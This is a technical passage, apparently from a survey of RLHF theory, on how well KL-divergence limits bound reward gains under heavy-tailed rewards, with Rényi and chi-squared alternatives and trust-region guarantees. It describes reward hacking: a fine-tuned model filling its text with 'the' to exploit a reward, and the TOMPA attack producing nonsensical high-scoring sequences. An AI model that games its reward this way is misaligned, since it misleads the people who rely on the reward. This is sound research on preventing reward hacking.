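All the ceilings so far need ψ(t) to be finite for at least one positive t. If it is, (ε + ψ(t))/t is a finite ceiling at every budget. If ψ(t) is infinite for every positive t, the reward is heavy-tailed, and policies within any positive budget, however small, can have arbitrarily large gains. Breuer and Csiszár (2013) proved the heavy-tailed case for finance in *Measuring Distribution Model Risk*. They asked how far a portfolio's expected profit could fall if the true distribution of market conditions lay within a given KL divergence of the estimated one. Their result concerns losses, but reversing the sign of the reward turns it into a result about gains.

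### A small probability of an enormous reward

Kwa and colleagues prove the failure with an explicit policy. Choose a threshold s and a constant c. The policy gives responses with rewards above s a total probability of q = c/s and gives the remaining probability to all other responses. Within each group, the relative probabilities stay as they were under π_ref. If p is the reference probability of a reward above s, the divergence is that between two biased coins:

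KL(π‖π_ref) = q·log(q/p) + (1 − q)·log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

When the mean reward is finite, p falls faster than 1/s, so q is larger than p once s is large enough. The second term is then negative, and since q is below 1,

KL(π‖π_ref) ≤ (c/s)·log(1/p)

The policy moves probability q − p from rewards below s to rewards above s, so its gain is at least (q − p)(s − r̄), which tends to c as s grows. With a heavy tail, log(1/p) grows more slowly than any multiple of s, so the divergence tends to zero. The constant c can be any number, which completes the proof.

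With an exponential tail, log(1/p) grows in proportion to s, so the KL divergence required for the same policy's gain stays fixed as s grows. It grows without limit with a normal tail, because log(1/p) then grows like s².

For example, suppose a reference response has a reward above s with probability 1/s² for every s ≥ 1. The mean reward is then 2. The table shows the policy with c = 10.

| Threshold s | Share above s, reference | Share above s, policy | KL(π‖π_ref), in nats | Gain |
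|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 0.596 | 19.8 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1% | 0.082 | 20.0 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | 0.1% | 0.0105 | 20.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a trillion | 0.001% | 0.00015 | 20.0 |

At s = 10,000, the proof guarantees a gain of at least about 10 with a divergence of about 0.01 nats. The actual gain is 20, because rewards above s average 2s under this distribution. The gain can also grow while the divergence shrinks. If the policy gives rewards above s a probability of s^(−0.8) instead of c/s, then at s = 10 billion it gains 200 with a divergence of less than a millionth of a nat. All but one in 100 million of its responses then have rewards no higher than s, and the relative probabilities of those responses are unchanged.

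The construction also works for language models. A language model can in principle represent any distribution over whole responses, because the probability of each token can depend on all the text before it.

Kwa and colleagues define a heavy tail by a limit, which excludes some irregular tails for which ψ is still infinite. Breuer and Csiszár's proof covers those too. In a slightly simplified version, we discard responses with rewards above a high cap, which adds almost no divergence, and tilt what remains. By convexity, ψ(t) for the capped reward is at most t times the gain, so for any fixed t the gain grows without limit as the cap rises. If we choose t so that t times the gain equals a small number δ, the divergence of the tilt is at most δ. As the cap rises, the required t falls to zero, so the gain, δ/t, grows without limit.

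### What a KL budget controls

This problem arose in insurance and risk management before it arose in language-model development. *What's in a ball?* (Kruse, Schneider and Schweizer, 2015) examines which distributions lie within a given KL divergence of a reference model of losses. The tail of the reference matters because part of the divergence is the average, under the new distribution, of the negative log of the reference density. For a normal reference, this negative log grows like the square of the reward, so a finite divergence keeps the average squared reward finite. For an exponential reference, it grows in proportion to the reward, so a finite divergence keeps the mean finite. For a reference with a power-law tail, it grows only like the logarithm of the reward, so a finite divergence keeps the average logarithm of the reward finite but allows the mean to be infinite.

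A smaller KL limit does not help, because mixing a small amount of any permitted distribution into the reference gives the same kind of tail at a smaller divergence. Kruse and colleagues conclude that every KL ball around a lognormal distribution, a standard model for insurance losses, contains distributions with no finite mean, however small the ball. The lognormal has finite moments of every order, so finite variance does not prevent the failure.

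### Exponential tails at the boundary

Between these cases are rewards for which ψ(t) is finite up to some largest value T and infinite beyond it. For the exponential reward, ψ and its slope both grow without limit as t approaches T, and a tilted policy exists for every gain. But ψ and its slope can also both be finite at T. The tilted policies then run out at a budget of T·ψ′(T) − ψ(T). For larger budgets, Breuer and Csiszár show that the supremum of the gain is

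(ε + ψ(T)) / T

and that no policy attains it. Since KL(π‖π_ref) = KL(π‖π_T) + T·G − ψ(T), a policy that spends the whole budget falls short of the supremum by KL(π‖π_T)/T. This shortfall is zero only for π_T itself, whose gain is too small.

Suppose the reward has a density proportional to e^(−x)/x³ for x above 1, so that T = 1. Tilting with t = 1 cancels the exponential and leaves the 1/s² tail of the earlier example. The resulting policy, π_T, gains 0.646 at 0.483 nats. For any larger KL limit ε, the supremum of the gain is ε + 0.163, or 2.163 at 2 nats. A policy can come within 0.001 of that 2.163 by putting about 0.008% of its probability on rewards above 10,000 and otherwise following π_T. Because π_T has a heavy tail, Kwa and colleagues' construction adds the extra 1.5 units of reward with a KL divergence from π_T of less than a thousandth of a nat.

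*Almost Worst Case Distributions in Multiple Priors Models* (Csiszár and Breuer, 2015) examines where such nearly optimal distributions lie. In the example, they get closer to π_T as their gains approach the supremum, although π_T itself gains less than a third of the supremum at 2 nats. The paper covers many other divergences, including those that average a convex function of the probability ratio. For these, an optimal distribution exists either at every budget or only below some critical budget.

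### Why a maximum reward may not help

A language model with a maximum response length has a highest-scoring response, so ψ(t) is finite for every t and a KL limit formally bounds the reward improvement. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote. They treat a reward as effectively heavy-tailed if it takes large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well over its range.

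Capping the reward in the previous example does little to limit the gain. With the same 1/s² tail and a cap of one million, one reference response in a trillion reaches the cap. Raising the total probability of those responses to 0.052% uses 0.01 nats of KL divergence and increases the expected reward by 524. Hoeffding's lemma still gives a valid upper bound at this budget, but the bound is about 71,000. The capped reward has a standard deviation of only 5, so the small-budget formula √(2·Var·ε) gives a gain of 0.70. That formula is accurate here only for budgets far below 0.01 nats, and a developer with a few million samples would see no sign of the error.

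Kwa and colleagues also produced the problem in training by fine-tuning Pythia 1B, a small open language model, with PPO. The reward was an ordinary reward model's score plus a heavy-tailed term based on the number of times "the" appeared. The training program adjusted the KL penalty towards a target of 0.5 nats and limited responses to 256 tokens. Midway through training, the model wrote reasonable text that used "the" more often than usual. Later the word filled its responses, and the reward passed one billion. The experiment shows that an optimiser can find such responses when the reward favours a common word, but not that ordinary reward models contain anything similar.

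### How heavy are the tails of real reward models?

In 2024, Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the rewards from two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and an OpenAssistant model based on Pythia 1.4B. They scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens with both models. They also used Starling alone to score 16,000 texts of at most 133 tokens, which Llama 2 7B-chat had written from prompts of five random tokens.

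The OpenAssistant model's scores were close to normally distributed. Starling's scores for Llama's texts were too, though their tail was longer towards low rewards than towards high ones. Starling's scores for random tokens were harder to interpret. They were slightly skewed towards high rewards and had heavier tails than a normal distribution, and one outlier could have come from a heavy tail.

Kwa and colleagues also used the Hill estimator, which averages the logarithms of the ratios between the highest values in a sample and a threshold just below them. If the tail falls like 1/s^β, the estimate stays near 1/β as the threshold varies. For Starling on random tokens, it was around 0.20 over part of the range, which on its own would suggest a tail like 1/s⁵ and hence no KL limit. It fluctuated elsewhere, and they judged the result consistent with a light tail. For Llama's texts, the estimate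 did not stabilize at all. Another weakness is that adding a constant to every reward changes the estimate, and comparison data do not determine that constant.

A sample of 16,000 texts covers only KL divergences up to log 16,000 = 9.7 nats, the divergence reached by keeping only the highest-scoring text. To look beyond this range, Kwa and colleagues searched for high-scoring token sequences with Accelerated Coordinate Gradient, a method for finding inputs that make a model misbehave. They ran it for 1,000 iterations on sequences of 133 tokens, and the best sequence had a reward of 2.2377.

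Its log-probability under Llama was −1,339.70, so producing it 1% of the time costs about

0.01 · (log 0.01 + 1,339.70) = 13.35 nats

The paper gives this total correctly, although its formula has the wrong sign before 1,339.70. It reports a gain of 0.02571, but its expression for the gain, 0.01 · (2.2377 − 0.3329), equals 0.0190. Changing the minus sign to a plus gives the reported figure, so Llama's average reward may have been −0.3329. With the same KL divergence of 13.35 nats, a policy could instead sample only from the best 1 in 630,000 of Llama's responses.

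This calculation also indicates how large a reward would make a response dangerous. Mixing in a small share of a single response raises the expected reward by roughly that share times the response's reward, and adds to the KL divergence roughly the same share times minus its log-probability. Dividing the first quantity by the second gives the gain per nat, which is about 0.002 for Starling's best sequence. A sequence equally improbable under Llama would need a reward above 1,300 to gain one unit per nat. The search found nothing close to that, but it was one method applied to one reward model, and Kwa and colleagues say that a stronger search could change the answer. The results make heavy tails unlikely for these two models on ordinary text. They are weaker evidence about newer reward models, or about rewards that don't come from a neural network, such as trading profits.

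### Changing the reward or the divergence

The simplest remedy is to bound the reward, for example by replacing every score above some maximum with that maximum. The ceilings for bounded rewards then apply to the clipped score. Kwa and colleagues note that this suits some problems and distorts others. Developers of game-playing agents have long clipped changes in score to the range from −1 to 1, but a trading agent with clipped rewards would receive the same penalty for every loss beyond the limit, however large.

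The alternative is to leave the reward alone and use a divergence that penalises large probability ratios more heavily. Write w for the ratio π/π_ref. The chi-squared divergence is the reference average of (w − 1)²:

χ²(π‖π_ref) = E_ref[(w − 1)²] = Σ_y π(y)²/π_ref(y) − 1

Because w averages to 1 under π_ref, the gain is the reference average of (w − 1)(r − r̄). The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality then gives

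G ≤ √( Var · χ²(π‖π_ref) )

where Var is the variance of the reward under π_ref. The bound needs a finite variance and nothing else about the tail. It is exact when w − 1 is proportional to r − r̄, which is possible as long as no response would then need a negative probability.

For small, evenly spread changes, χ² is about twice the KL divergence, so the bound is approximately √(2·Var·KL). When a policy makes rare responses much more common, χ² can be far larger than the KL divergence. In the example with rewards capped at one million, the policy that gained 524 at a KL divergence of 0.01 nats has a χ² of about 275,000. A χ² limit of 0.02 would have guaranteed a gain of no more than 0.70, which is the maximum that √(2·Var·KL) wrongly gives for 0.01 nats.

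Without the cap, the variance is infinite and this guarantee no longer holds. Hölder's inequality extends the argument to other powers of w. For any α > 1, a limit on the reference average of w^α bounds the gain if the reward has a finite moment of order α/(α − 1). For α = 3 this order is 1.5, and a reward with a 1/s² tail has a finite moment of that order.

*Distributionally robust tail bounds based on Wasserstein distance and f-divergence* (2021) gives the corresponding result for tails. If the reference probability of exceeding s falls like 1/s^β, the largest probability of exceeding s under any distribution within such a limit falls like 1/s^(β(α − 1)/α). The chi-squared divergence (α = 2) therefore halves the exponent. When β = 2, α = 2 gives an exponent of 1, which is too small for a finite mean, while α = 3 gives 4/3, which is large enough. Under a KL limit, the largest probability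 falls only like 1/log s.

Kruse and colleagues find these divergences too strict for some models of risk. Around a lognormal distribution, for instance, the divergences allow only slightly heavier lognormal tails and exclude power laws, which a cautious insurer might want to consider. The researchers therefore designed intermediate divergences that allow some power laws and still give a finite worst case. A developer who wants to limit a policy, by contrast, uses the limit to exclude such tails.

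### Rényi constraints of order above 1

*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes limiting the Rényi divergence D_α with α above 1. The formula for D_α is the same as for orders below 1, and D₂ equals log(1 + χ²). For orders above 1, D_α is never smaller than the KL divergence, so limiting D_α to ε is at least as strict as limiting KL to ε.

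If the budget is too small for the policy to use only top-scoring responses, the best policy has the form

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · max(r(y) − h, 0)^(1/(α−1))

where the threshold h is such that the policy uses exactly its budget. The weights grow as a power of the reward, whereas exponential tilting makes them grow exponentially. For α = 2 they are a straight line above h. As α increases they become flatter, and in the limit every response above the threshold has the same weight.

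The truncation removes responses with rewards below h, while the slower growth of the weights limits the influence of extremely high rewards. Zhang and colleagues instead attribute this limiting effect to the truncation. Dropping low-reward responses is a side effect that a KL limit avoids. In the three-response example, the order-2 policy at χ² = 1.8 gives A, B and C probabilities of 0, 0.6 and 0.4, whereas the exponentially tilted policy always leaves A some probability.

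Their bound on the gain assumes a sub-Weibull reward, whose tails fall at least as fast as exp(−x^θ) up to scale. For θ below 1 this includes many heavy tails but excludes power laws. Suppose that the reference average of exp(|r − r̄|^θ/C^θ) is at most 2 for some scale C. Then

G ≤ C · ( 2^(1/θ) · [D_α(π‖π_ref) + K]^(1/θ) + 2 )

where K depends only on α and θ. The bound is finite at every budget, which a KL limit cannot guarantee for θ below 1. It grows like ε^(1/θ), so with θ = ½ it eventually grows with the square of the budget.

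The bound does not vanish as the budget goes to zero. For θ = ½ and α = 2, the smallest K that the proof allows is about 9.1, and at a budget of zero the bound is about 335·C, although the only permitted policy is then π_ref itself, with no gain. The Cauchy-Schwarz bound fills this gap for orders of 2 and above, because D_α ≤ ε implies χ² ≤ e^ε − 1, and so

G ≤ √( Var · (e^ε − 1) )

With θ = ½, the variance is at most 24·C², which limits the gain to 0.49·C at a budget of 0.01. This second bound grows exponentially, and the bound by Zhang and colleagues becomes lower at about 12 nats.

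### Training with a Rényi penalty

Zhang and colleagues compared penalties of orders from 1 (the KL divergence) to 10 by training a policy with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning method that scores several responses to the same prompt against one another. The policy was Qwen2.5-1.5B, after supervised training on conversations, and a smaller Qwen model supplied the reward. A stronger reward model scored the results as a stand-in for the true reward. All runs used a penalty weight of 1 and lasted up to 1,500 steps.

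The original reward looked roughly normal, so the team made its tails heavier. They kept the sign of each standardised reward and raised its absolute value to the power 6, 8 or 10. This preserves the ranking of responses and makes a normal reward sub-Weibull with θ equal to 2 divided by the power, so the eighth power gives θ = ¼.

With the transformed rewards and a KL penalty, the training reward generally kept rising as the policy moved away from the reference, while the stronger model's score rose and then collapsed. With orders from 2 to 10, the stronger model's score typically rose and levelled off. It also increased more smoothly with the training reward, and did so throughout the range the runs covered.

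These results favour the Rényi penalty, but the tails are not the only difference between the runs. The eighth power turns a reward of 2 into 256, so a penalty weight of 1 becomes very small relative to high rewards. Because D_α is at least as large as KL, the same weight also penalises the same policy more heavily at higher orders. A KL penalty with a larger weight might have prevented some of the collapse. Gains depend on high rewards, but the main numerical check on the tails compares the averages of exp(t·r) at t = −0.4, which depend mainly on very low rewards. In the KL run, this average is about three million times as large for the transformed reward as for the original.

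In another set of runs, the team added noise from a Weibull distribution with shape between 0.2 and 0.5, shifted to average zero. Training remained stable at orders from 2 to 10, but the results include no KL run for comparison. This problem also differs from the one in Kwa and colleagues' theorem because the noise leaves the expected reward of every response unchanged. It can disturb the training updates without giving any policy a higher expected gain.

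The last experiment used TOMPA, an attack that trains a policy to produce high-scoring token sequences even when they make no sense as text, instead of adding heavy tails by hand. Qwen3-1.7B was trained against an 8-billion-parameter reward model, which received the token IDs directly, without the prompt. Under a KL penalty, the attacked model's reward kept rising, while a separate reward model's score for the decoded text rose and then fell. With penalties of order 2 and 4, both scores tended to rise and then level off, and the attacked model's rewards had a lighter upper tail. This is better evidence that the choice of penalty matters with an unmodified reward model, though the penalty weight was again 1 throughout. It does not establish that the reward was heavy-tailed under the reference policy, because the tails were measured on rewards collected during the attack.

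### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling has a safeguard that a KL limit lacks, which is that it never makes any response more than n times as likely as before. Its Rényi divergence from the reference is therefore at most log n at every order. Zhang and colleagues use the slightly sharper bound

D_α(π_n‖π_ref) ≤ (1/(α − 1)) · log( n^α / (α(n − 1) + 1) )

where π_n is the best-of-n policy, and combine it with their bound on the gain. For a sub-Weibull reward, the gain of best-of-n then grows at most like (log n)^(1/θ). This is the correct rate, since the largest of n independent Weibull rewards grows equally fast.

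If the reward has a finite mean, the gain is finite for each n, because the largest of n rewards cannot exceed the sum of their positive parts. With the 1/s² tail, the expected maximum is close to √(πn). A gain of 20 requires n of about 154 and a KL divergence of about 4 nats, compared with 0.0105 nats for the policy in the table.

The safeguard disappears if a policy uses best-of-n only occasionally. Zhang and colleagues give an example in the setting of Russo and Zou, where an analyst choosing among n estimates reports the largest with probability c/log n and otherwise picks at random. A policy can likewise return the best of n responses with probability 0.1/log n and an ordinary reference response the rest of the time. By convexity, its KL divergence is at most 0.1 nats, whatever n is. If a reference reward exceeds x with probability exp(−√x), the gain is 0.8 for n = 1,000, 1.5 for a million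 and 2.9 for a trillion. The gain has no upper limit but grows only like log n, so with a tail of this kind an optimiser would need a very large number of samples to exploit the failure of the KL limit by sampling alone.

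## Sequences of actions and repeated updates

The bounds so far treat a whole response as a single choice. But a language model chooses one token at a time, a robot chooses a movement many times a second, and training changes both through hundreds of updates. The bounds carry over almost unchanged to sequences of actions, because the divergences of the separate choices add up to a single total. Divergences between successive updates don't add up this way, so after many small updates the policy's divergence from the starting policy can be much larger than their sum.

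### The divergence of a whole trajectory

A trajectory τ is a sequence of states and actions. In state s_h, the policy picks an action a_h with probability π(a_h|s_h), and the environment moves to s_{h+1} with probability P(s_{h+1}|s_h, a_h). For a language model, the state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the environment appends that token to the text. The probability of a trajectory is the probability of its initial state multiplied by the action and transition probabilities at every step.

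Now divide the probability of τ under π by its probability under π_ref. The initial state and the transitions contribute the same factors to both, so they cancel, and only the policies remain:

log( Pr_π(τ) / Pr_ref(τ) ) = Σ_h log( π(a_h|s_h) / π_ref(a_h|s_h) )

Averaging both sides over trajectories from π gives the chain rule:

KL(trajectories) = E_π[ Σ_h KL( π(·|s_h) ‖ π_ref(·|s_h) ) ]

*Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) proves it this way for conversations, and *Guided Policy Search as Approximate Mirror Descent* (2016) uses the same cancellation for robots with normally distributed movements. The rule also explains a common way of applying the penalty to language models. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this method, in which training subtracts λ times the log-ratio at every token and adds the reward model's score at the end. The sum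 of the subtractions over a response is, on average, λ times the full divergence.

The states in the chain rule must come from the updated policy. Suppose the reference turns right at a first junction 1% of the time and the updated policy does so half the time, a KL divergence of 1.614 nats. After a right turn, the updated policy always takes an action that the reference takes 1% of the time, a divergence of 4.605 nats. The total is 1.614 + 0.5 · 4.605 = 3.92 nats. With states from the reference policy, the sum would be only 1.66 nats, because the reference seldom reaches the state where the two policies differ most.

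### The bound for the total reward

The return is the total reward along a trajectory. It is a function of the trajectory, so the Donsker-Varadhan argument applies to it directly. If the return is sub-Gaussian under π_ref with variance proxy σ², then

G ≤ σ√(2 · total KL)

Here σ describes the total return rather than the reward at one step. A response of 500 tokens with an average divergence of 0.01 nats per token has a total divergence of 5 nats, so its gain is at most σ√10 = 3.16σ. At 5,000 tokens, which is not unusual for a reasoning model, the same divergence per token gives a total of 50 nats and a gain of at most 10σ.

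How the ceiling grows with length depends on whether the reward is given once at the end or at every step. At a fixed divergence of δ nats per step, the total divergence over H steps is Hδ. If the reward is a single final score with the same σ at every length, the ceiling is proportional to √H. If each step has its own reward, independent of the others under π_ref and with variance proxy σ₁², then σ² = Hσ₁² and the ceiling is Hσ₁√(2δ), which is proportional to H.

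For long responses, a very small divergence per token can be enough for a large change. Raising a success rate from 1% to 99% requires 4.503 nats, which is 0.0009 nats per token over 5,000 tokens. A total of 50 nats would in principle be enough to guarantee success at a task that the reference policy completes once in 5 × 10²¹ attempts. The bound depends on the total divergence, so a per-token figure has to be multiplied by the response length.

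### Text generation and random environments

A language model can reach the exact frontier because it controls every random choice in the sequence. Let W(s) be the average of exp(t·r) over the ways in which π_ref might complete the text s. Choose each token with probability

π_t(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) · W(s followed by a) / W(s)

When we multiply these probabilities along a response, each W cancels with the next, leaving the tilted policy, π_ref(y) · exp(t·r(y)) / W(prompt). The tilt at each token depends on how the text is likely to continue, so a token can gain probability long before any reward arrives. Kwa and colleagues use a similar construction to turn their reweighted distribution of responses into a policy. Their proof requires deterministic transitions and a return that depends only on the final state, and text generation satisfies both conditions.

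In a random environment, tilting the trajectories also changes the transition probabilities. It makes lucky outcomes more likely after a given action, which no policy can do. For example, suppose an agent chooses once between a safe option with a reward of 0.6 and a gamble with a reward of 1 or 0, each equally likely. The reference policy chooses each option half the time, for an average reward of 0.55. Tilting the trajectories with t = 5 raises the probability of gambling to 79% and the gamble's chance of winning to 99%, for an average reward of 0.91. But a real agent that gambled 79% of the time would still win only half its gambles, so its average reward would be 0.52, less than the reference policy's.

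Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, derives this failure in general. The derivation rewards randomness in the policy, which amounts to using a uniform reference policy. If the agent infers its actions from the tilted trajectories, the value of an action becomes

reward now + λ · log E[exp(V(next state)/λ)]

where V is the value of a state. One very good outcome can dominate this average even if bad outcomes are more likely, so the agent takes risks that it should avoid. *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (2018) describes the inferred next states as ones that "conspire" to produce good results, and *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey, uses the term optimism bias.

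Levine's remedy is to hold the transitions fixed and optimise only the policy. With a general reference policy, the solution is

π(a|s) ∝ π_ref(a|s) · exp(Q(s, a)/λ)

Q(s, a) = reward now + E[V(next state)]

V(s) = λ · log E_ref[exp(Q(s, a)/λ)]

The agent takes an ordinary average over the environment's random transitions and an exponential average only over its own actions. Working backwards from the last step gives the best policy for each λ, and these policies trace the true frontier between reward and KL. When each action determines the next state, the ordinary and exponential averages over next states are equal, so the tilted trajectories are also correct.

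The bound based on the full return still holds in a random environment, but it can be very loose. In the gambling example, the payoff has a range of 1, so at 0.1 nats the bound for bounded rewards allows a gain of 0.224. But the agent controls only the choice between options worth 0.6 and 0.5 on average. Those values have a range of 0.1, which lowers the bound to 0.022, and the largest possible gain at any KL budget is 0.05. A language model that talks with people or runs searches also controls only part of the outcome, since it does not choose their replies or the search results.

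### When the parameters limit the policy

A neural network cannot move its probabilities independently, because each parameter affects many of them. For a small update, there is an exact formula for what this costs. Let θ be the parameters, with π_ref as the starting point, and let u(y) be the score vector, the gradient of log π_θ(y) with respect to θ. Its average under π_ref is zero. The policy gradient g and the Fisher information matrix F are

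g = E_ref[u · r]  and  F = E_ref[u uᵀ]

A small change v in the parameters brings a gain of about gᵀv and a divergence of about ½vᵀFv, in either order of the arguments. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality,

(gᵀv)² ≤ (gᵀF⁻¹g) · (vᵀFv)

If the step may use δ nats, vᵀFv is at most 2δ, and the best first-order gain is

G ≈ √(2δ · gᵀF⁻¹g)

The step that achieves it is proportional to F⁻¹g, the natural gradient.

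The quantity gᵀF⁻¹g is the part of the reward's variance that the parameters can express. To see this, fit r − r̄ as closely as possible, in the least-squares sense under π_ref, by a weighted sum wᵀu of the scores. Setting the derivative of the squared error to zero gives Fw = g, so the best weights are w = F⁻¹g. This is the content of a theorem by Kakade (2002), in *A Natural Policy Gradient*, who states it for the long-run values of actions. The fitted part wᵀu has variance wᵀFw = gᵀF⁻¹g. What remains is uncorrelated with every score, so the two variances add:

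Var(r) = gᵀF⁻¹g + variance of the remainder

Hence gᵀF⁻¹g ≤ Var(r), so the best gain is at most √(2δ·Var(r)), which is the leading term of the small-budget expansion. The policy's best gain equals this limit multiplied by the correlation between the reward and its best fit.

In the three-response example, suppose that one parameter raises or lowers the probability of C and leaves the ratio of A to B at two to one. The score is 0.9 for C and −0.1 for A and B. That gives g = 0.15 and F = 0.09, so g²/F = 0.25, compared with a reward variance of 0.45. At 0.01 nats this policy can gain about 0.071, while an unrestricted policy can gain about 0.095. The restricted policy gains less because changing its parameter cannot make B more likely relative to A.

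Several papers describe the same projection in other ways. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015) credits Konda and Tsitsiklis with observing that a limited policy's gradient depends on only part of the advantage function, which measures how much better each action is than the policy's usual behaviour. *Functional Natural Policy Gradients* (2026) defines the natural gradient as the projection of the advantage onto the changes that the policy class allows. *Advanced Policies* (2020) covers the case where redundant parameters leave F without an inverse. A pseudo-inverse is used instead, and the possible solutions differ only in ways that do not affect the policy.

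For a sequence, u is the sum of the scores of all the actions. Variation due to randomness in the environment is part of the remainder, because no parameter can express it. In the gambling example, the payoff has a variance of 0.1275. The choice of option accounts for 0.0025 of this, or 2%, which is the most that even a policy with complete freedom over its actions can use.

The formula is accurate only for small steps, because the curvature of the policy class matters at larger ones. An exception is a policy whose log-probabilities are linear in θ, up to normalisation. Tilting it by a fitted reward wᵀu only adds t·w to θ, so the tilted policy stays in the class. *Compatible Natural Gradient Policy Search* (2019) uses this property to solve the trust-region problem exactly for the fitted reward.

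The choice of direction can make a large practical difference. On a problem with two states, Kakade found that the natural gradient reached the best policy about ten million times faster than the ordinary gradient. Step size also matters. Schulman and colleagues compared their trust-region method, TRPO, which had a limit of 0.01 nats per update, with a natural gradient method that used a fixed penalty coefficient. TRPO learned hopping and walking gaits that moved simulated robots forward, while the natural gradient method did not, even with the best step size from the range they tried.

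### Guarantees of improvement

The papers that introduced trust regions to reinforcement learning also contain inequalities between reward and divergence. These are lower bounds on the gain, though they are easy to confuse with the ceilings. They apply to an update that already looks like an improvement on data from the old policy, whereas a ceiling applies to every policy within the budget.

The difficulty they address is that changing the policy changes the states it visits. Let J(π) be the expected return when a reward h steps in the future counts γ^h times as much as one now. The advantage A(s, a) is the return from taking action a in state s and then following π_old, minus the return from following π_old throughout. Let M be the largest absolute advantage. The surrogate gain S(π) adds up the average advantage of the new policy's actions in states that the *old* policy visits:

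S(π) = Σ_h γ^h · E[A(s_h, a)], with s_h from π_old and a from π

Schulman and colleagues prove that for every policy π

J(π) − J(π_old) ≥ S(π) − (4γM/(1 − γ)²) · max over s of KL(π_old(·|s) ‖ π(·|s))

The proof compares the two policies by running them side by side, coupled so that they usually choose the same action. The surrogate correctly accounts for the first disagreement and goes wrong only after it, so its error is second-order in the probability of disagreement. If γ = 0, later states don't count and the penalty disappears. The penalty also disappears when a whole response counts as one action, because the surrogate then equals the gain exactly.

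The penalty is large when γ is close to 1. With γ = 0.99 and M = 1, its coefficient is 39,600. Suppose the advantage has a standard deviation of 0.5 in every state. A step of δ nats in each state then has a surrogate gain of about 50√(2δ). At 0.01 nats, the surrogate gain is about 7, but the theorem guarantees only that the return will not fall by more than 389. The guaranteed gain is largest at about 0.0000008 nats, where it is 0.03. The bound is loose partly because the proof uses TV² ≤ KL. *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) uses Pinsker's inequality in the tighter form TV² ≤ KL/2, which would halve the coefficient.

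The theorem extends a result by Kakade and Langford (2002) in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*. Their update mixes a small share α of a new policy into the old one. They multiply returns by 1 − γ, so the scaled returns lie between 0 and the largest possible reward r_max, and write 𝔸 for the new policy's average advantage in the states the old policy visits. With α = (1 − γ)𝔸/(4r_max), the scaled return rises by at least 𝔸²/(8r_max). For 𝔸 = 0.1, r_max = 1 and γ = 0.99, mixing in 0.025% of the new policy guarantees a gain of at least 0.00125.

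TRPO itself limits the average divergence over states instead of the maximum, because a separate constraint for every state is impractical. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, later justified the average. They bound the change in return on both sides:

S(π) − B ≤ J(π) − J(π_old) ≤ S(π) + B

B = (2γM′/(1 − γ)²) · √(½ · average KL)

M′ is the largest absolute value, over all states, of the new policy's average advantage in a state. The old policy is in the trust region and has a surrogate gain of zero, so the policy with the best surrogate gain in the region has a gain of at least zero. If the region limits the KL divergence, averaged over states that the old policy visits, to δ, then updating to that policy cannot lower the return by more than √(2δ)·γM′/(1 − γ)². Achiam and colleagues apply the upper bound to costs such as damage, which a robot must keep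 below a limit while it learns.

This worst case is also loose. At δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and M′ = 1 it allows a loss of 1,400, although the return cannot exceed 100 if rewards lie between 0 and 1. The chain rule gives a tighter bound in this case. If the process stops after each step with probability 1 − γ and only the reward at the last step is kept, that reward averages (1 − γ)J(π). The stopped trajectories contain 100 actions on average, so their divergence is 1 nat with the arguments in TRPO's order. By Pinsker's inequality, the average last reward changes by at most √½, and the return by at most 70.7 in either direction. Achiam and colleagues' bound is tighter when M′ is below about 0.05, as it may be if no single action matters much.

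*Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) restates TRPO's guarantee for models that learn from checkable answers, and notes that it holds for either order of the KL divergence because total variation is symmetric. To be practical, the method replaces the largest divergence over prompts with an average over a batch, so the restated guarantee no longer applies to it.

### Many small steps

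A limit on each update does not limit the total. Suppose the reward is normal under the starting policy with variance σ², and each update uses δ nats, measured from the policy just before it, in the best possible way. An update then tilts the policy by √(2δ)/σ. The reward stays normal with the same variance, and its mean rises by σ√(2δ). After k updates the tilts have added up to k√(2δ)/σ, so

G = kσ√(2δ)  and  KL(π_k‖π_ref) = k²δ

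The table shows this for δ = 0.01.

| Updates | Sum of the step divergences, in nats | KL from the start, in nats | Gain, in units of σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 1.41 |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 14.1 |

These gains are consistent with the square-root bound. The total divergence after k updates is k²δ, so the bound is σ√(2k²δ) = kσ√(2δ), and each row attains it exactly. The bound gives a wrong ceiling only if someone uses the sum of the per-step divergences, kδ, in place of the total. For 100 updates, that ceiling would be 1.41σ, a tenth of the actual gain.

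The same thing happens with right-or-wrong rewards, which are never normally distributed. Ten updates of 0.01 nats each can raise a success rate from 1% to about 50%. The ten updates sum to 0.1 nats, but the final policy's KL divergence from the initial policy is 1.6 nats.

The total divergence can be much smaller or larger than k²δ. It is closer to kδ if the updates push in unrelated directions, as noise would, and can be zero if they undo one another. For an example where it is far larger, suppose the starting policy gives some response a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰, the first update raises this to 0.1% and the second to 10%, with the other responses keeping their relative probabilities. The two steps have divergences of 0.22 and 0.37 nats, but the final policy is 22.7 nats from the start. The first divergence is small because the response is still rare after the update, and the second is small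 because the response already had a probability of 0.1% before it.

Updates accumulate in the same way when the penalty is fixed instead of the step size. If each round uses the previous round's policy as its reference, k rounds with penalty λ produce the same policy as one round with penalty λ/k. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) analyses training of this kind. With a normally distributed reward, k rounds produce a gain of kσ²/λ at a divergence of k²σ²/(2λ²) from the original policy. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) resets the reference from time to time during long training runs. Each reset returns the measured divergence to zero but does not change how far the policy is from the original model.

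### Clipping, and training without a penalty

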